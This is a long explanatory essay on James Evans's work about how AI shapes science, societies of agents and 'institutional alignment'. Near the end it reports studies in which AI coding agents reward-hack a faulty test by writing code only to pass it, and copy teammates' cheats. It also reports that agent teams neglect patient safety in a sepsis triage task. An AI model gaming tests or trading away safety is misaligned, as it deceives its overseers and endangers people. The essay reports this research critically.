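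Conor also pointed out that AI may suit a narrower set of topics to begin with. This is close to Evans's own explanation, but they disagree about whether AI draws scientists away from other topics. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same scientists before and after they started using AI and compare them with similar colleagues who didn't. Another reader thought the study defined AI so broadly that its results might simply reflect long-term trends in science. This reader asked why, if logistic regression counts as AI, every statistical test shouldn't count too.

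The best counterexample is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared proteins whose structure was unknown before AlphaFold with proteins that already had a known structure. Basic research on the first group grew by 15 to 40% relative to the second, so AlphaFold moved scientists towards proteins they had neglected. Early-stage drug development hasn't shown a similar increase so far. BERT would also miss many of these studies if they used AlphaFold's predictions without mentioning AI in the title or abstract.

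Farrell thinks AI mainly worsens a problem that career incentives had already created. When scientists find a kind of paper that gets through peer review, others copy it, and language models are very good at copying a genre. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth (2026) likewise blames universities and funders for rewarding papers and grants because these are easy to count. Scientists who must keep producing results choose safe projects, and AI helps them finish those projects faster.

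Evans's research supports this view. He told Gizmodo, in *AI Could Be Making Scientists Less Creative*, that the effect resembled one he had described in 2008, in which scientists began to cite fewer, newer papers from fewer journals as journals moved online. AI can't have been the main reason for that, but it could still strengthen an old incentive, and a large enough career advantage would push even scientists who prefer unusual questions to use it. If incentives are the cause, better AI alone won't solve the problem.

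Narrowing isn't always bad, as Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026) noted. Hao and colleagues concede that overlapping work can help scientists replicate results and find practical solutions. Evans has found that results hold up more often when separate communities test them. Lonely crowds could do some of this checking by accident, but not if they all rely on the same data and software.

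### New senses for AI

Evans uses AI constantly and doesn't want scientists to give it up. He told Gizmodo that funders should slow the shift of resources into AI research and preserve other approaches. He told Brown that funders should also pay for data collection and for work that AI can't yet improve. His more ambitious proposal is to treat AI "not just as a cognitive device, but also as a sensory device".

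Evans explained this on Big Brains with the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of the *Umwelt*, the part of the world that an animal can sense. A tick needs to sense only hair, a certain warmth and an acid that mammals give off to find blood. People have a richer *Umwelt*, but it also has limits. For example, dogs can smell Parkinson's disease years before doctors can diagnose it.

Human limits have also shaped most scientific data. Engineers designed X-ray and MRI images for doctors to look at, and discarded information that a doctor's eye couldn't use. AI can find patterns in these images that doctors miss, but it can't recover the discarded information. Evans wants AI to help decide what to measure, so that the sensor and the system reading it develop together, as an animal's senses and behaviour do. He notes that telescopes, microscopes and other new instruments led to many of science's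 big advances.

This is a sensible remedy if scarce data keep scientists away from new questions, but it doesn't remove the public goods problem. A scientist who builds an instrument may spend years without publishing, while others can quickly analyse the data it produces. New senses also don't guarantee new fields. A machine that could smell Parkinson's disease would first of all improve diagnosis, which is an old problem.

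### Models that know only the past

Evans's second remedy uses language models to recognise surprises. He told Carroll that he had received a $20 million government grant to build "chronologically trained" models, each trained only on text written up to a certain date. When a new paper, patent or product appears, the model calculates how improbable it was given everything before it. A model also trained on later work couldn't do this properly, because it would already have learned from the developments it was supposed to find surprising.

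The next step is to give the model the improbable result as a fact and see how its other predictions change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that one drug works against a cancer and a 1 in 2,000 chance that a related drug does. A trial then shows that the first drug works, and the model raises the second drug's chance to 1 in 10. Because that is 200 times the earlier estimate, researchers should probably test the second drug soon. Evans thinks a single surprise could make thousands of such hypotheses likely enough to test and let governments fund them much faster than they do now.

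Carroll asked whether this would make experiments unnecessary. Evans said it wouldn't, because the surprise has to come from an experiment. Unlike these models, his human-avoiding model proposes ideas before anyone has tested them.

Evans wants to know what is true, but a language model estimates how likely people are to write something, which depends on fashion as well as truth. The method also magnifies mistakes. In 2025 *Science* retracted a much-disputed paper about bacteria that supposedly grew using arsenic. A model that had accepted the result would have recommended many related experiments, all based on the same error. Surprising results most need replication, but a system built to act on them quickly leaves less time for it.

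### Scientists as philosophers

Evans expects such systems to change what scientists do. He told Carroll that scientists would have to become something like philosophers of science, deciding which kinds of hypotheses they were willing to consider while machines produced the hypotheses and in some cases tested them.

In an early trial of AI colleagues, two AI agents, Lambda and Omega, joined the Nobel laureates Arieh Warshel and Thomas Sargent on a panel at a conference that Evans and Xu hosted in Beijing in November 2025. Brown reports that the agents struggled to keep up with the conversation, partly because of sound problems. A panel discussion is a poor test of research ability, but Evans concluded that designers must build curiosity and disagreement into such agents, or the agents will chase the same benchmarks as the scientists who use AI now.

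He is less comfortable with the knowledge these machines may produce. He told Carroll that AlphaFold2 learned a function unlike any equation in a biology textbook, and that researchers who tried to compress such models found that they stayed large. For some complex systems, he suggested, the simplest accurate equation might run to 500 pages. He compared this future with Ted Chiang's 2000 short story in *Nature*, in which human scientists can only interpret discoveries made by "metahumans" whose work they no longer understand.

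Evans also makes a comparison with a chip factory. He says that when Intel moved production from Silicon Valley to Ireland, engineers had corrected some 15 million errors in the old plant and no longer knew why it worked so well. They tried to reproduce everything about it, including its orientation to magnetic north. The new plant still broke, for reasons they didn't understand, and they had to adjust it until it worked again.

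The factory shows why understanding has practical value. Carroll objected that science should let us predict what would happen if conditions changed, which the engineers couldn't do. Evans replied that large models could become a "factory for counterfactuals", answering many such questions even if nobody can summarise how. That helps only if the answers hold outside the conditions the model learned from, which is where the factory failed. Evans admitted he shared Carroll's mixed feelings.

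### How well his expectations hold up

In the same interview, Evans expected AI to contribute most where physics, chemistry and biology meet, because systems there behave differently at different scales. He thought it less likely to discover new things about basic physics and other subjects that great minds had studied for centuries, though at least one earlier discovery is evidence against this view.

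Hao and colleagues mention an AI system that found new ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), an operation mathematicians have studied since the nineteenth century. The new methods suit particular computer hardware, and they speed up AI itself because AI systems depend on matrix multiplication.

Evans could reply that a faster way to multiply isn't a new law of physics. That would defend part of his forecast, but not the idea that long human effort leaves little for AI to find. He was thinking of AI as fitting complicated functions to large datasets, but a search for better ways to multiply needs no new measurements, because a computer can check each answer. His account of AI use following the data therefore explains less about mathematics than about the natural sciences in the *Nature* study.

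AlphaFold2 is a clearer test of his claim about finishing fields. He told Carroll that it had "kind of killed structure prediction", but Hill and Stein found that scientists still determine protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, and seem to use the predictions to help.

Ordinary papers support Evans's argument better than famous breakthroughs do. Requarth describes a December 2025 study in *Science* of more than two million preprints, which are papers released before peer review. Scientists who used language models posted up to 60% more manuscripts. Complex writing had traditionally been associated with a better chance of publication, but in papers written with AI it was associated with a worse one, perhaps because polished prose was hiding thin work. This suggests that many scientists are using AI to publish more, which their careers reward, but it doesn't confirm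 that science covers fewer topics, since thin papers can still span many subjects. Another study that Requarth cites measured variety more directly, though in more than 2,000 college admissions essays rather than in research. Each additional human essay added more new ideas to the pool than each additional AI essay, and the gap widened as the pool grew.

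## From cultural technologies to societies of agents

The *Nature* study treats AI as a tool that scientists can choose whether to use. In March 2025, between the study's first and final versions, Evans co-wrote an article in *Science* arguing that people should see large language models in general this way. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) called the debate about models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived" and placed the models alongside print, markets and bureaucracies, as a way for people to use information that others have produced.

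They mainly compare language models to prices. A price condenses information about harvests, wages and demand into one number, which a buyer can act on without knowing the details. A language model likewise condenses the text it learned from and loses much of it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Evans made a similar point in his conversation with Carroll, where he described language models as a map of the cultural world.

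Farrell and colleagues thought people mistake these systems for agents because stories have always passed on information through invented characters, such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit. They thought a real agent perceives a changing world, revises its beliefs about it and sets itself new goals. In their view, existing AI was very far from this and making large models larger wouldn't change that, though other kinds of AI might become agents one day.

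A reader of Farrell's newsletter post introducing the article (2025) objected that it gave no reason for calling language models, but not steam engines, a social technology. A reasonable answer is that a steam engine may change society but doesn't store or rearrange what people know. The harder problem is that a social technology can also be an agent. The article also lists bureaucracies as social technologies, and a bureaucracy can pursue goals that nobody in it would have chosen.

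The article also discusses whether large models will make culture more uniform. They might, because they are most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare or new. As a remedy, the four suggested "society-like" groups of models that hold different perspectives and debate one another, a version of Evans's ecology of AIs.

### Simulated societies and personal agents

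A model trained on the writing of many kinds of people can also imitate them. Evans told Big Brains that he had expected such imitations to become less accurate as more simulated people interacted. If one simulated person was 90% accurate, he thought, two interacting might be 75% accurate and a group only 50%. Work by his group and others now suggests that groups may instead be easier to predict than individuals. Individual errors can cancel out in a group, as they did among Galton's fairgoers, provided the simulated people don't all err in the same direction.

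Some of these simulations contain hundreds of thousands of agents. Evans wants governments to use them to test how a policy might affect voting, segregation or polarization before trying it on people. He said that when his team gives agents the same mix of political preferences as the public, the agents polarize at roughly the same rate as the public and for roughly the same reasons. In *Rediscovering and Redesigning the Social World in the Age of AI Agents*, a webinar for the Luohan Academy, a research institute that Alibaba founded, Evans (2025) extended the plan to whole cities, economies and countries. According to the abstract, models still struggle to simulate realistic variation in human performance, among other things.

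The *Science* article gives a reason for caution, because its four authors expect large models to be least accurate in new situations, and a policy that nobody has tried is one. Polarization is an easier test, since the training data contain many descriptions of it. Evans's chronologically trained models could provide a harder test by forecasting how people responded to a policy introduced after the training data end.

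Evans also pointed out that authoritarian governments could test versions of their propaganda on a simulated public until they found one that worked. He had other worries about personal agents, which will search for information and make deals on their owners' behalf. Rich people and companies will have more of them, and agents loyal to their owners may filter out whatever the owners dislike and so divide society further.

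His evidence that platforms can counter this comes from a study of Community Notes, which lets X users add context to misleading posts. People who were rebuked directly by other users retreated further into like-minded groups, while those who gradually learned through Community Notes that others doubted their posts went on to explore unfamiliar political information. Evans concludes that platforms will have to bring divided groups back into conversation. He doesn't explain why a platform would do so if division kept users more engaged.

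### A debate inside one model

By January 2026 Evans was also describing societies inside single models. Reasoning models are language models trained, by rewarding correct answers, to write out their working before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), with Evans as last author, proposed that this working resembles a debate among several perspectives, which the paper calls a society of thought.

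The researchers gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models, including a close relative of each reasoning model. Another AI model then counted conversational behaviours in the answers. At equal length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than its relative's to contain questions and answers to them, 21 points more likely to shift perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile opposing views. For QwQ-32B, the gaps were 46, 38 and 34 points.

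The same judge also estimated how many voices each piece of working contained. Kim and colleagues tested these estimates on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed, and found a correlation of 0.86 with the true number of speakers. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show whether the judge would find several voices in the notes of one person who keeps having second thoughts.

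To test whether conversation improves reasoning, Kim and colleagues intervened in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of internal activity that goes with words like "Oh!" used to express surprise, and strengthened it while the model solved number puzzles. One puzzle was to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy on 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they pushed the pattern in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

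It is less clear that conversation explains this improvement. Strengthening a random conversational pattern beat strengthening a random non-conversational one by only about 4 points, so most of the gain seems specific to surprise. Strengthening surprise also made the model check its results much more often, which a person can do alone. Kim and colleagues estimate that checking and similar habits account for less than a quarter of the effect. They call the rest direct, which means only that the habits they measured don't explain it.

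A training experiment provides better evidence. Kim and colleagues first trained one copy of a small model on dialogues and another on single-voice solutions to the same problems, then rewarded both for correct answers. After 40 steps, the first had reached about 38% accuracy and the second 28%. With a different small model, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. Conversational behaviour also increased in a model that was not first trained on dialogues and was rewarded only for accuracy and correct formatting. The models in these experiments had only three billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion. The tasks were number puzzles and spotting false headlines.

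Even if the debate is real, its participants share the same parameters and training, so it is more like one person arguing with themselves than a debate between the separate scientific communities whose independence Evans values.

### The next intelligence explosion

Evans opened a workshop on social reasoning at IVADO, an AI research consortium in Montreal, on 10 March 2026. According to *Social Reasoning and the Ecology of Thought* (Samiei, 2026), Evans said that knowing is inherently social because people almost never build an understanding from scratch. He described science as an economy of attention tuned to surprise as well as prediction, and warned again that AI was drawing researchers towards questions with plenty of data.

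He took the social view much further that month in *Science*. An intelligence explosion usually means that an AI improves itself until a single machine far surpasses humanity. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) consider this picture almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living together. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and law let institutions do things that no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, didn't know what the accounts did for the economy.

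They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with what may eventually be trillions of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and then combine the results. They compare the outcome to a growing city.

The history shows that groups can outdo their members, but it is weaker evidence against the idea of a single powerful AI. Nobody could enlarge a brain, so human intelligence had to grow mainly by connecting people, but engineers can enlarge a model. A million copies of one model working for one company might also behave more like a single actor than a city.

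The usual method of aligning AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Evans and colleagues liken this to a parent correcting a child and say that it can't scale to billions of agents. Taken literally, the argument is weak, since a company can train a model once and run any number of copies. The argument is stronger if it is about what raters see. They usually see one model's answer to one person, so they can't correct harm that appears only when agents deal with each other. This also counts against the caregiving that Evans used to recommend, which also pairs one carer with one AI.

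They propose replacing the parent with institutional alignment. A court works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and they want AI agents to have similar roles. Governments would have AI systems built around values such as equity and due process, and these systems would check those of companies and of other branches of government. Companies' systems would check the government's in turn, and people would hold some of the roles throughout.

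In their example, a labour department's AI audits a company's hiring algorithm for disparate impact, meaning results that disadvantage one group even if nobody intended them to. Suppose the algorithm accepts 30 of every 100 men who apply and 18 of every 100 women. The women's acceptance rate is then 60% of the men's, below the 80% threshold that US agencies use as a rule of thumb. An AI could run such checks on far more applications than human inspectors could, and look for combinations of traits that they would miss.

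The department would still need access to the company's data and the power to order changes. Someone would also have to answer for the auditor's own mistakes. At the IVADO workshop, Beba Cibralic of RAND, a research organization, suggested keeping every AI agent in use tied to a person or institution that society can hold accountable. Evans and colleagues write that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a role, but identity matters a great deal when something goes wrong.

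### Did Evans change his mind?

In 2025 Evans co-wrote an article that called it a mistake to see large models as intelligent agents. A year later he wrote about billions of interacting minds and said that an intelligence explosion had, in a sense, already begun.

The best argument that the 2025 article and the 2026 essay are consistent begins with the fact that both reject the idea of a lone superintelligence and direct readers' concern to institutions instead. The 2025 article had already recommended societies of models, and the 2026 essay cites it to support the claim that language models contain human social intelligence in an external form. A model can be a cultural technology on its own and become part of an agent once someone gives it tools, memory and a task.

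The first objection concerns the word "mind". The 2025 article treated the characters that chatbots present as fictions, and compared them with Peter Rabbit. The 2026 essay presents the perspectives inside a reasoning model as a community that argues, verifies and reconciles. The arrival of reasoning models can't explain this difference, because the 2025 article had already discussed "chain of thought" models and counted them as cultural technologies. Two of Evans's co-authors, Farrell and Shalizi, still hold the earlier view. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they call it a scandal that the 1990s dream of a singularity still shapes debate.

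Evans seems to have changed his view of what AI is but not his view of what society should do. Some of the change may only reflect who he was writing with, since the 2025 article had four equal authors and Evans had talked of AIs that audit one another since at least 2023. But the shift matters for policy because an agent that can act against its user's wishes, unlike a library catalogue, needs supervision while it works.

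### Collective stupidity

The network scientist Petter Holme calls Evans and his colleagues his greatest role models, but disagrees with them in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He argues that if groups can be cleverer than their members, they can also be more stupid. The two effects may now roughly cancel out, in which case a society of AI agents would soon reach the same limit as the human society it learned from. His example is the diminishing returns of academic science, and Evans's own research on crowded fields supports it.

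Holme also distrusts analogies with human society, although he admits to using one himself. Commercial pressure may soon make AI agents quite unlike people, and then a century of research on human teams would be little help in understanding them. Finally, he warns against trusting promises of a breakthrough from people with a stake in it. The *Science* essay lists Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team among the affiliations of all three authors.

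### Two tests of institutional alignment

In November 2026, two studies of AI teams gave a better idea of which institutions work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write programs to pass a set of tests, but one test was faulty and no correct program could pass it. They could report the fault or accept failure. The instructions forbade cheating by writing code just to satisfy the faulty test.

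Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then added an AI reviewer, much like the auditors Evans proposes, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of 172 agents, or 34%, cheated after seeing these attempts in the record. Nearly all the attempts were marked as rejected, but their code still showed agents how to pass the test.

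Honest teammates helped more, provided they spoke up early. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning about the faulty test cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But once a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. So a labour department's AI that caught a biased algorithm would have to be careful about what it let other agents learn from the case. Human courts publish verdicts partly to deter others, but they can also punish. Vaid tested labels, reviews and warnings, but not penalties.

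These results support Evans's belief that rules and roles shape what agents do. When agents working alone were told in one sentence that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents in teams who didn't get that sentence and whose shared record was still empty, only 4 of 68 did. But the agents' training also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Evans and colleagues contrast institutions with individual virtue, and in these results individual virtue was the most reliable protection against cheating.

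In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied carelessness instead of cheating. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. This was impossible, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 a patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and money.

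A single agent usually put more weight on safety than a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so an operator can't predict from one task how a team will behave on another.

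Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix dangers they noticed. These differences accounted for about 84% of the gap, though they explained the results of the news task less well. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat.

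Putting one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change anyone's work, helped more. The most reliable arrangement combined this safety lead with a written statement of the safety goals. In a separate test on consulting proposals, an ethics lead with authority over the team but outside its chain of command also worked well, at least for the older model that had shown the clearest gap.

This is encouraging for the labour department's AI, which would also stand outside the company and have a definite job, but less so for the hope that many agents will keep each other honest by disagreeing. The remedy that worked also gives one agent a great deal of power, and under Evans's constitutional argument someone would have to check that agent too. Neither study settles whether more varied teams would do better. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models and never mixed them within a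 team. In Vaid's experiment with the reviewer, the trouble came after detection, so more varied auditors might not have helped.

### Who studies AI, and who pays

Evans's writing later in 2026 dealt more with human institutions. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, an essay by Weyl, Evans and White that Noema published on 21 July, describes three ways AI could go wrong if institutions don't adapt. Work could change faster than people can retrain or bargain, so productivity rises without making most people more secure. Machines could produce text and code faster than people can check them. And governments could use AI to watch people more cheaply and concentrate power, unless rights of appeal and civil liberties grow at the same pace.

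The third danger complicates the *Science* essay, because a labour department that can inspect every hiring decision in the country could also use that ability to track workers. Evans and his co-authors had proposed that courts and companies have their own AI systems to check the government's. Weyl and colleagues add that the people affected must be able to contest the government's decisions.

In *The Research We Need to Understand A.I. Is Falling Apart* (*New York Times*, 6 September 2026), Farrell, Gopnik and Evans recall that the social sciences arose to make sense of the Industrial Revolution. They argue that AI calls for a similar effort, just as the Trump administration has cut federal funding for it. Many social scientists have moved to AI companies, whose research may favor the companies' ambitions over the public interest. Farrell (2026), in *How should social science think about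 AI?*, quotes the article's complaint that the companies prefer "smoothing the A.I. transition" to questioning it. He also suspects, without attributing the view to Gopnik or Evans, that some of the companies' money is meant to make an unpopular technology more acceptable.

Evans is a visiting researcher at Google, which competes with the companies that Farrell names, OpenAI and Anthropic. The society-of-thought study came partly out of Google, where its first author, Junsol Kim, worked on it as a student researcher. Evans's most optimistic work on societies of agents therefore comes from the kind of arrangement that he and his co-authors want the public to stop depending on. That doesn't make the study wrong, and Evans may know the pressures he describes better than most critics do.
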